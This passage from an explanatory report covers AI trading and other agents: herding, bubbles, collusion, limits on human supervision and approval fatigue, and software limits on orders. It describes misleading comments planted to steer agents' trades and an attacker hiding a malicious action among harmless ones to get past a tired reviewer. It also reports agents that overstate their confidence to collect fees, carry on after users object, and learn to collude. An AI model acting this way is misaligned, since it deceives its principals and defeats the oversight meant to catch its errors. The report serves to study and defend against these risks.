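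This is consistent with Alpha Arena, where Claude mostly bet on rising prices and Gemini readily bet on falling ones. Correlation measures whether models change their behaviour in the same direction from one scenario to the next. A model that usually buys and one that usually sells can both become more pessimistic in response to the same news.

The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the link with ability is less certain than the statistics suggest. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with any other model. The remainder isn't all error, since two good models may both be right to react to a price trend.

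### The same agreement can help or hurt

The researchers then simulated a market for a single stock over 100 rounds. The stock's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later dropped to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model that received a noisy estimate of the true value. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it.

When the information was accurate, the price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced more of the random traders. In markets made up entirely of agents, the remaining gap between the price and the true value was about $1.30 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap.

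In the last experiment, every agent also read eight market comments each round. Generic, mixed comments did little harm. In another version, all eight comments claimed the value estimate was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When the true value jumped to $120, an agent that believed this would estimate it at $92 to $96, so it would sell at $100 when it should buy. With only agents trading, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

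The test was harsh because the false comments were unanimous, were repeated every round and included an instruction. The random traders couldn't be misled because they ignored all information, and the market had no well-informed investors to buy the underpriced share. Each market contained copies of only one model, so the experiment shows the effect of shared false information, but not how much extra harm comes from similarities between different models. The most capable of the three models did worst, which fits the researchers' theory, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

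A similar problem could arise outside finance. Suppose a shared list of malicious addresses wrongly includes one that belongs to a payment company. A shop whose security agent blocks that address loses a few hours of card sales. If agents at 5,000 shops block it, the error also seriously harms the payment company, even though each agent relied on a source that is usually right.

### When each agent has its own information

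The Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports a more reassuring result. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. The price started at 50. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see the earlier trades. A trader who copies the majority of earlier trades regardless of their own signal is herding.

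The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. On average, the agents followed their own signals in 61% of decisions in one version of the experiment and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The agents traded the same way whatever their signal in no more than 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the agents did so, they traded against the crowd.

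The agents avoided herding partly because they ignored useful evidence. In one round, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four straight sales. An agent with a bad signal still bought, reasoning that the signal left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, which gave it an expected value of 30. It didn't consider that the four sales probably meant other traders had received bad signals too.

Herding is sometimes the best choice for an individual. Suppose the first two traders buy on good signals, the price stays at 50 and the third trader gets a bad signal. Two good signals outweigh one bad one, so the asset is worth 70 on average and the third trader should buy. But the fourth trader learns nothing from that purchase, because the third would have bought with either signal. The first two signals are both wrong 9% of the time, and everyone who follows them then buys a worthless asset.

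Hansen and Lee also tested agents whose prompts told them when herding would be profitable. In the version where signal-following had been 97%, these agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would have good reason to tune its agents the same way.

Copies of a model can also share a quirk. The original signals were white for good and blue for bad. When the researchers used red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

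### Bubbles in mixed markets

In Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, following the crowd paid much more often. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and their forecasts set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the value of the dividends. If everyone forecasts 80, the price is about 79, so an inflated forecast nearly comes true.

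Agents earned more for more accurate forecasts, and nothing for a forecast that was off by more than 7. Suppose five agents keep forecasting 80 while the sixth sticks to 60, the correct valuation. The price is then about 76, so the five are off by about 4 and get paid, while the sixth gets nothing. The sixth can earn more by joining them, which would push the price still further from 60.

The researchers tested 15 models, each in markets with copies of itself. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five models formed bubbles at least some of the time, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. Human players had formed bubbles in five of six markets.

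Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six formed bubbles on their own, but the mixed market produced bubbles in about half of 50 runs. Some runs were calm for 25 periods before prices rose sharply. The researchers also put one GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always formed bubbles. Both models stopped forecasting 60 and followed the trend. Gemini predicted the other agents' forecasts and earned 38% more than the Qwen agents, but the bubbles formed and burst faster than with six copies of Qwen. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously, earned less and slowed the bubbles down.

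The agents in this experiment submitted forecasts and couldn't run out of money, so real investors would have stronger reasons to sell as the price climbed. Gemini 3 Flash also recognised the experiment, which dates from 2008, and sometimes used its price formula, which wasn't in the prompt. But *LLM TRADING* (Henning, Ojha et al., 2025) found a milder version of the same pattern when agents placed actual orders. Prices stayed near the asset's value in two of the three mixed markets, and the third formed a bubble, though a smaller one than people typically produce.

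### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What the agents know | What sets the price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | The same value estimate and comments | The balance of buying and selling | Accurate prices, unless the shared comments are false |
| Hansen and Lee | A private signal and earlier trades | A formula that responds to each trade | Little herding, unless the prompt says when it pays |
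| Saxena and colleagues | The dividend, interest rate and past prices | The average forecast | Bubbles in about half of the mixed markets |

The agents in the first two experiments behaved similarly because they relied heavily on the information in their prompts. Whether this is safe depends on where that information comes from. If nine agents each have an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all nine have the same signal, they are wrong together 30% of the time. Real trading agents get much of their information from the same prices, company filings and news, so they are often closer to the second case.

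The difference between the second and third experiments comes mainly from the rewards. Hansen and Lee paid agents according to what the asset was really worth, which others' trades couldn't change. Saxena and colleagues paid them for predicting a price that depended on everyone's predictions. A long-term investor is closer to the agents in Hansen and Lee's experiment, while a trader who must sell by Friday is closer to those in Saxena and colleagues' experiment.

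How agents learn also affects how they react. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund that could fail if too many left. Programs that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even from a strong fund, because each failure during training had made staying look worse, while withdrawing always earned a small, certain amount. Language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was neither strong nor weak, some withdrew and others stayed, because they guessed differently about what the others would do.

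### Would a variety of models help?

Ross and colleagues argue that using models from different developers won't solve the main problem, because pairs of models from the same developer were not significantly more correlated than other pairs. This is weak evidence, since only about three of their 21 pairs shared a developer.

In their theory, using different model families helps up to a point. Suppose 30% of the variance in an agent's errors comes from its model family, 20% from information that all agents share and 50% from the individual agent. The errors of two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and those of two agents from different families have a correlation of 0.2. In a large market divided equally among four families, the average correlation is about 0.28. Adding more families would bring it closer to 0.2 but never below, because all agents would still share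 the same information. However, *Machine Spirits* reports that a mixture of models can be unstable even when most of them are stable on their own.

An individual firm has little reason to choose a weaker model for the sake of variety, because it would bear all the losses from its worse decisions but share the benefit of a steadier market with every other investor.

Central banks are now studying these effects. *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is building with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. It was still under way in late November 2026, and BIS has announced no results. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks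 to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's work with other countries on trading agents will focus on herding.

### Do trading agents learn to collude?

Agents can also act together because it benefits all of them. According to Jakubowski (2026), *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Financial Policy Committee member Jonathan Hall has warned that trading agents could collude. Collusion would not require them to make an agreement or exchange messages.

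Suppose two agents know that a $44 share is worth $50, and every share they buy raises the price by one cent. Each pays the final price for all its shares. If they compete, each does best by buying 200 shares. The price rises to $48 and each makes $400. If each buys only 150, the price stops at $47 and each makes $450. Other investors are worse off, because they sell to the agents for less and the price reflects less of what the agents know.

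This restraint is hard to maintain because if one agent buys 150 shares, the other can make $506 by buying 225. Collusion therefore usually requires a way to notice and punish an agent that buys more.

Trading programs can learn to collude without being instructed to. Hansen and Lee cite simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) in which programs that learned by trial and error earned higher profits than they should have under competition. Dou and colleagues found two ways this can happen. In the first, the programs traded cautiously and punished each other with aggressive trading after suspicious price moves. In the second, all the programs learned to avoid aggressive trading after bad luck during training. Anand and colleagues' programs learned to avoid staying invested in a similar way, after funds failed. The second kind of collusion doesn't involve punishment, so a regulator who looked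 only for retaliation would miss it.

Those programs trained over many repeated rounds, whereas a language model usually starts trading with fixed weights. The closest evidence for language models is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went. Sellers in such a market can see each other's prices directly, but a trading agent sees a price that many investors' orders have moved, so it would find it harder to tell whether a rival had started buying more.

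## When can a person usefully supervise an agent's decisions?

The usual remedy for an unreliable agent is to put a person in charge of it. That person can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and step in, or check its decisions afterwards. Each arrangement catches different errors:

| Arrangement | What the person must see | Time it takes | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The proposed action, its likely effects and the evidence for it | Delays every decision | Single bad decisions, including irreversible ones |
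| Watching with power to intervene | What the agent is doing and is about to do | No delay, but constant attention | Mistakes that unfold over several steps |
| Review afterwards | A complete record of decisions and results | No delay | Reversible mistakes, and patterns across many decisions |

A person can't usefully approve an action if the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, links 31 of them to uninformative approval requests. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

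A person supervising an agent has to notice a mistake in time to stop it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. Supervision made these designs less likely to succeed in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they paid less attention to the parts of the page the agent wasn't using, and some missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

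The chance to step in may also come too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 60 incidents in which an error had already spread beyond the conversation with the agent. In 54 of them, the user could intervene only late or not at all. In 42 incidents, the agent carried on after users objected or tried to interrupt. Because these are collected failures, they don't show how often supervision fails, but they are evidence that a stop button needs testing.

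A person who reviews an agent's decisions afterwards can find patterns that no single decision would show, such as trading too often or usually being overconfident, but can't recover a completed payment.

### What is a review worth?

Suppose an agent errs in 3% of its decisions, each error costs $50,000, and a reviewer catches 70% of errors before the agent acts. The average value of a review is

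error rate × catch rate × loss per error − cost of delay per minute × minutes

Review saves 0.03 × 0.70 × $50,000, or $1,050 per decision, before counting the cost of delay. A five-minute review therefore gains $550 if waiting costs $100 a minute, but loses $450 if waiting costs $300 a minute. It breaks even at $210 a minute. At $300 a minute, the reviewer would have to decide within three and a half minutes to avoid a loss.

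Reviewers also block some good decisions. If they wrongly stop 2% of the correct ones, at $10,000 each, the gain falls by another $194.

The catch rate is usually the hardest of these numbers to know. If it were 14% instead of 70%, review would save only $210, and a five-minute wait would cost more than that even at $100 a minute.

### How often do people notice an agent's mistakes?

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases.

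In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond running the required tests, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants ran a targeted check that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread the result in five of those.

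When participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so their confidence was not a useful warning. Time spent was a better clue. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A firm that limits reviews to five minutes may therefore catch a much smaller share of defects than it measured without a time limit.

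Programming skill helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Other research also finds that expertise reduces over-trust. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Army cadets at West Point followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time on an easy identification task, compared with 18% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-trust was weakest among experts doing their own kind of work, who have a reason to check. But the professional analysts in Microsoft's phishing experiment still often accepted the agent's mistaken "harmless" verdicts.

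The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. An interface that lets reviewers approve in one click but requires a written reason for refusal therefore pushes them towards approval. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance.

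### Approval fatigue

The largest recent experiment on approvals comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

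An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). A second safeguard adds little if it misses the same things as the first, and the testers caught only six commands that the check missed. Using both would have stopped 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions, and the comparison doesn't show how often the check blocked safe commands. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many barely read them. By contrast, they reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because it is dangerous, but they do seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

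Some users stop reviewing altogether. In the study of file damage, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had let the agent act without asking. A security manager quoted in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 practitioners, expects the same in security operations, with analysts skipping one review because the model has been working well, then skipping more, until the model is making decisions nobody has formally delegated to it.

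A visible failure can restore a supervisor's attention, but perhaps not for long. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure. They fixed only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between, though that figure comes from six people.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to show how asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. An automated guard decides which of 125 actions to send to a reviewer, and the rest go ahead without review. The reviewer catches every dangerous action it receives until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

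| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire this way, which Turan didn't test on real people. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions for review, hiding a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones gets it approved 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer still catches it.

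Most of the security practitioners interviewed wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to human analysts. This makes sense only while the analysts have time to read the alarms properly.

Supervision can also weaken the skills it requires. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. A firm can also measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by inserting known errors among the requests, as Anthropic did.

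### Do explanations help?

An AI's explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-trust when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone, but could increase it otherwise.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, in which participants used different displays to look for errors in the work of an agent that uses websites. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and participants found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the process. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with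 it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Because the studies were small, they could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

Evidence that a reviewer can check quickly, such as the screenshots in the university's security reports, seems more useful than an account of the agent's reasoning. A reviewer also needs to know how sure the agent was. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty from 26 of 108 reports before filing them. The analysts may have had good reason to be certain, but later readers couldn't tell that the agent had been unsure.

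Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-trust, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The reviewer then does more of the work, so this method suits a large contract better than a queue of thousands of alerts.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

In selective escalation, the agent acts alone when its confidence is above a set level and hands all other decisions to a person. This saves the person's attention for the cases where it is most likely to help.

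Suppose the agent in the earlier example makes 1,000 decisions and gets 30 wrong. Each review takes five minutes, and delay costs $300 a minute. Reviewing every decision saves $1,050,000 but costs $1,500,000. Suppose instead that a person reviews only the 100 decisions the agent is least confident about, and that these include 20 of the 30 errors. Those reviews save 20 × 0.70 × $50,000, or $700,000, and cost $150,000, for a net gain of $550,000.

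If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, those 100 cases will contain only about three errors. Reviewing them then saves $105,000 but costs $150,000, a net loss of $45,000, and the other 27 errors go unchecked.

Simple overconfidence is easier to fix. If an agent always overstates its chance of being right by 20 percentage points, the firm can raise the cutoff by 20 points, as long as the stated figures don't bunch up at 100%.

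An escalation rule can use facts that software can check, such as whether a search returned any records. The alert-triage system that Tsegai and colleagues built retrieved at least one record before reaching a final decision on every attack alert, but four of the seven attacks it missed came from investigations in which at least one search had returned nothing.

### The Confidence Game

An agent may also overstate its confidence because it benefits from doing so. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds.

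A completed task is worth 1 point to the user. The user can always complete it alone, but this takes effort worth 0.50, leaving a net gain of 0.50. Delegating carries a fee of 0.10, so it is better when the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. Only the agent knows whether its task is easy or hard, and it reports either high or low confidence. Able agents get easy tasks 80% of the time, and less able agents get them 20% of the time.

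Honest agents report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever will earn them the most in fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know which kind of agent they have or how capable it is, and must delegate to find out whether it would succeed.

If strategic agents also told the truth and the user expected this, a report of high confidence would always mean an easy task, and the user would blame any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust if it failed. Truthful reporting by strategic agents therefore can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

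In equilibrium, a user who delegates only after high reports faces three possible cases:

- If the agent's reputation would survive a failure, a strategic agent always reports high confidence.
- If one failure would cost it the user's trust, it compares this round's fee with the next. Let δ be the weight it puts on this round and 1 − δ the weight on the next. Bluffing on a hard task gains δ times the fee and has an 85% chance of losing 1 − δ times the fee. It therefore bluffs on every hard task if δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ), which means δ above about 0.46. Below that, it bluffs on only some of them.
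- If the user would stop trusting it after any high report, even a successful one, it always bluffs when this round matters more than the next, and sometimes bluffs otherwise.

Trust can make the problem worse, because a user who trusts an agent is more likely to excuse its failures, which makes bluffing safer for the agent. Agents can also gain by understating their confidence, but only if the user thinks most agents are strategic.

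A user can still gain from delegating to an agent that might be bluffing. Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or less able. Half of all tasks are then easy. If strategic agents always report high confidence, two-thirds of high reports come from easy tasks, and the average chance of success after a high report is about 62%, just enough to justify delegating. After one failure, that chance falls to about 45%, and the user stops delegating.

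Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to one language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in 100 situations with different levels of trust and different weights on the two rounds. The prompt stated the true chance of success, so the model did not need to estimate it. It still reported high confidence 56% of the time on hard tasks, compared with 98% on easy ones.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. It bluffed on about 72% of hard tasks where the only equilibrium was to bluff on all of them. Its choices nearly always matched its stated payoff estimates, but those estimates were too pessimistic. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report, when the user was certain to delegate. It also expected less than half of the second fee when its reputation was secure. A model that predicted the user's behavior better might therefore bluff more.

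The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent and should maximise its fees. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents inflate their confidence without such an incentive, and it tested only one model.

The effect also appeared on real multiple-choice maths questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. It was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 in the game. The difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 29 points to 14 in the game, so its reports became less useful for deciding which answers to check. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time when asked directly and 74% of the time in the game.

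The researchers calculated from the model's behaviour in the first experiment that a user who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains that honest agents would have provided. Suspicion helped with only 29% of this loss, because the other 71% came from information that the reports no longer contained and that no user could recover from them.

A vendor that charges for each case its agent resolves has an incentive to avoid escalating cases to a person, as does a developer that rewards a model for finishing tasks without help. A firm can reduce the risk of too little escalation by using past results to set the confidence level below which the agent must escalate, and by auditing a random sample of the decisions in which the agent was confident.

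### Choosing what to supervise

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives three criteria for deciding how closely to monitor an agent. The nonprofit wrote them for automated monitors that stop an agent or alert a person, but they are also useful for deciding where to focus human attention.

The first factor in deciding when to supervise an agent is the stakes, which are high when it handles financial data or changes critical systems and low when it schedules a meeting. The second is reversibility. Payments, deleted records and sent messages are hard to undo, unlike work in a test environment. The third is what the agent can do, which Partnership on AI calls its affordances. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions can fail in less predictable ways than one that follows a fixed procedure.

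Applied to trading, negotiation and network defence, the criteria suggest choices like these:

| Action | Stakes | Can someone undo it? | Agent's powers | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a security alert | Low | Yes | Reads logs | Review of a sample |
| Isolate an office laptop | Moderate | Yes, within minutes | Uses one fixed tool | Watching, with a quick way to reconnect it |
| Make small trades | Low per trade, but they add up | Only by trading again, at a cost | Chooses shares and amounts | Daily review |
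| Sign a large supply contract | High | Rarely | Commits the firm | Approval |

Some actions, such as closing a security alert, look easier to reverse than they are. The criteria also don't include what a firm loses by waiting, so the firm still has to work out whether approval is worth the delay.

### Is a human in the loop realistic at machine speed?

Approving every action soon becomes impractical. In Alpha Arena, Qwen made about 100 trades a day, which would take one person more than eight hours to approve at five minutes each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a serious failure reveals it.

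Finance and security professionals disagree about how much human approval to keep. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concerns that it may become harder to keep a human in the loop as agents move into market-facing work, and that agents could act too fast for the usual escalation procedures. Among the security practitioners interviewed, one analyst argued that waiting is riskier than making a mistake, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had automated parts of incident response. Another analyst considered automated action too risky, and an engineer wanted a person to review every assessment.

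Some members of the Bank's consortium also asked whether the risk is new, since trading algorithms already act faster than people. Others replied that AI systems are less predictable. A firm can examine a fixed algorithm's rules before using it but can't list everything a language model might do.

Many delegated decisions don't need to be made at machine speed. A buyer can usually wait an hour before signing a supply contract, even if agents negotiated it in seconds. For faster work, a person can approve a trading strategy in the morning instead of each trade. People already tend to move away from approving each action as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more.

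Approving a plan is useful only if the agent follows it, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers tend to assume it will. When the agent acts too fast for anyone to watch, software has to enforce the plan's limits. Stopping the agent can also do damage. Members of the Bank's consortium gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system but also blocks payments across the financial system. Whoever holds the switch therefore needs to know in advance what else depends on the agent.

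## Which technical limits stop a wrong decision from becoming a large loss?

Software can check an agent's actions faster than any human reviewer could. In the usual design, the agent only proposes actions, and an ordinary program carries out the ones its fixed rules allow. Only the program has the passwords for the trading account, so the agent can't bypass it.

In an example from an engineer's article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, a trading agent means to order 15.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether but misreads the decimal separator and proposes 15,500, worth about $40 million. A program checks the order against a $50,000 limit and rejects it. This check works regardless of why the agent made the mistake, and a planted instruction that fools the agent can't change the limit.

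*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, says the main engineering difficulty is building checks that a model can't bypass and that don't delay orders too much. The O'Reilly article argues that a 200-millisecond delay does far less harm than a duplicated $50,000 order.

### One order through the checks

An earlier example had a trading agent that held 250 shares but believed it held 400, because it had overlooked a cancelled order. Suppose the price is $44 and the agent decides to sell everything. A system along the lines of O'Reilly's design could handle the order like this:

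1. The program reads the position from the broker's ledger, the official record of what the account holds. It finds 250 shares, rejects the order for 400 and gives the agent the correct number. The agent proposes selling 250.
2. The program compares the price the agent used with the current one. While the agent was reasoning, the price fell from $44 to $42.50, or 3.4%. The firm allows a change of 2%, so the program cancels the order and sends the agent new data. The agent still wants to sell.
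3. The program tests the order against the firm's limits. At $42.50, the shares are worth $10,625, which is below the limit of $15,000 per order, and the agent hasn't reached its loss limit for the day.
4. The program checks for duplicates by computing a key from the decision's number and the details of the order. If the connection drops and the agent sends the order again, the program recognises the key. The key leaves out the market price, because otherwise a retry ten seconds later would look like a new order.
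5. The program sends the order to the broker, with an instruction not to sell below $42.
6. The program reads the broker's report. Only 180 shares sold before the price fell below $42, so the program records a holding of 70 and puts that figure in the agent's next prompt.

| Check | Error it stops | Error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the ledger | Selling shares the account doesn't hold | A mistake in the ledger |
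| Fresh data | Acting on an old price | New data that is false |
| Size and loss limits | A misplaced decimal point | A bad order below the limit |
| Duplicate key | Carrying out one decision twice | Deciding twice to do the same thing |
| Reconciliation | Treating a partly completed order as complete | A loss on the completed part |

If the agent sold because it misunderstood a news report, and the share soon recovers to $50, the sale will have cost its principal about $1,350 even though every check worked as intended. The order was affordable and permitted, and the agent had the right price and position.

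### Limits on size and limits on loss

A limit on each order does little about a mistake that repeats. All of Qwen's 1,418 trades in Alpha Arena could have passed one. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes agents that bet on future events, therefore combines five limits:

- the size of one trade
- the total value of all open trades
- the total at stake on one event, so that an agent can't place ten separate bets that all depend on the same election
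- the loss on one position, which the program closes once it has lost a set share of its cost
- the account's drawdown, meaning its fall from its highest value

An account that peaked at $12,000 and is now worth $10,200 has a drawdown of 15%. Once the drawdown passes its limit, the program stops opening new positions, but existing ones can still lose money.

A limit on size can also allow a large increase in risk. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives an example with put options, which let the buyer sell shares at a fixed price. An agent sells a put that may oblige it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets it sell them at $95 each. It collects $100 for the pair. If the shares become worthless, it loses $500 on them and keeps the $100, so its worst loss is $400. Without the second put, it could lose $9,900. A cap on the number of contracts would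 allow either order, so the program has to calculate the worst loss on the whole position.

Few systems have such limits. Wang and Saxena examined 26 systems in which language models help trade options, 22 of which can place orders. Of those 22, 10 enforce a limit outside the model before a trade, 5 have monitoring with a kill switch (which stops the agent at once), and only 4 cap the maximum loss. Yet 17 can trade without a person approving each order, and 13 can make trades with no upper bound on the loss. None verifies who wrote the text its model reads or compares its market data with a second source. These counts come from public code and documents, so they may miss undisclosed safeguards.

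Some of the controls have no effect in practice. One broker requires a trial run before an order, but the same agent requests and confirms it. Another has limits in its code but never checks options orders against them.

A limit is strongest when the broker applies it to the account. The broker Alpaca, for example, rejects uncovered options orders, so even a badly built agent can't run up an unlimited loss there, though it could through an account elsewhere. One system that Wang and Saxena examined also sends both halves of an options trade as a single order, so the protective half can't go missing.

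### Price ceilings and reversible containment

For a negotiating agent, the equivalent is a price ceiling in the software that signs the contract. One line of code comparing the price with the budget would have blocked the over-budget deals that Zhu and colleagues' buyer agents accepted. The comparison must use the total cost, because otherwise a $9,800 car with a $600 delivery fee would pass a $10,000 limit.

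The principal can leave the maximum price out of the agent's prompt, so that a planted instruction can't make the agent reveal it. But an agent that submits one price after another will eventually discover the maximum, so the software should also limit the number of attempts. A maximum price also doesn't guarantee a good one. If the seller would have taken $8,000, an agent that pays $9,990 stays within the limit but overpays by $1,990.

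An agent's permission to spend can also expire. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, describes authority that ends with the task. For example, an agent's search for a mortgage ends once the customer has one. With this limit, an agent that bought a car and then lost track of the purchase couldn't buy a second one.

In network defence, the aim is to make containment narrow, temporary and easy to reverse. An agent could block only the unfamiliar address that the suspicious server is sending data to, instead of isolating the whole server. Customers could still use the server, though an intruder might switch to another address.

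A time limit reduces the cost of a mistake. In the earlier example, wrongly isolating the server cost $10,000 over two hours. If the isolation ends after 30 minutes unless an analyst renews it, the mistake costs $2,500 and the action threshold falls from 10% to 2.7%. This works only if an analyst looks within half an hour, because otherwise the software will also reconnect a server that has a real intruder.

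Limiting the number of actions involves a similar trade-off, because it makes a poor agent less harmful but also much less useful. In the 10,000-alert example, a limit of 20 disconnections a day would prevent most of the 200 mistaken ones, but on average only one of the 20 would involve a real attack.

### Do these limits work in practice?

The largest body of evidence comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which followed two groups of cryptocurrency trading agents. The second group mostly traded with simulated money at live prices, and the researchers analysed 6,400 of its closed positions.

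These agents typically held positions worth five times the money put up, whether markets were calm or volatile. Forced closures rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest markets to 4.3% in the most volatile, where prices moved nearly six times as much. To keep the risk constant in the most volatile markets, the agents would have had to cut their leverage from 5 times to about 0.9.

Asking for more careful reasoning didn't help. The prompt told agents to work out the price at which the exchange would force a position to close. Agents stated this price in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but chose the same position sizes. Forced closures were more common when they stated the price (5.8%) than when they didn't (1.2%), which Barton and colleagues attribute to more aggressive agents being more likely to mention it.

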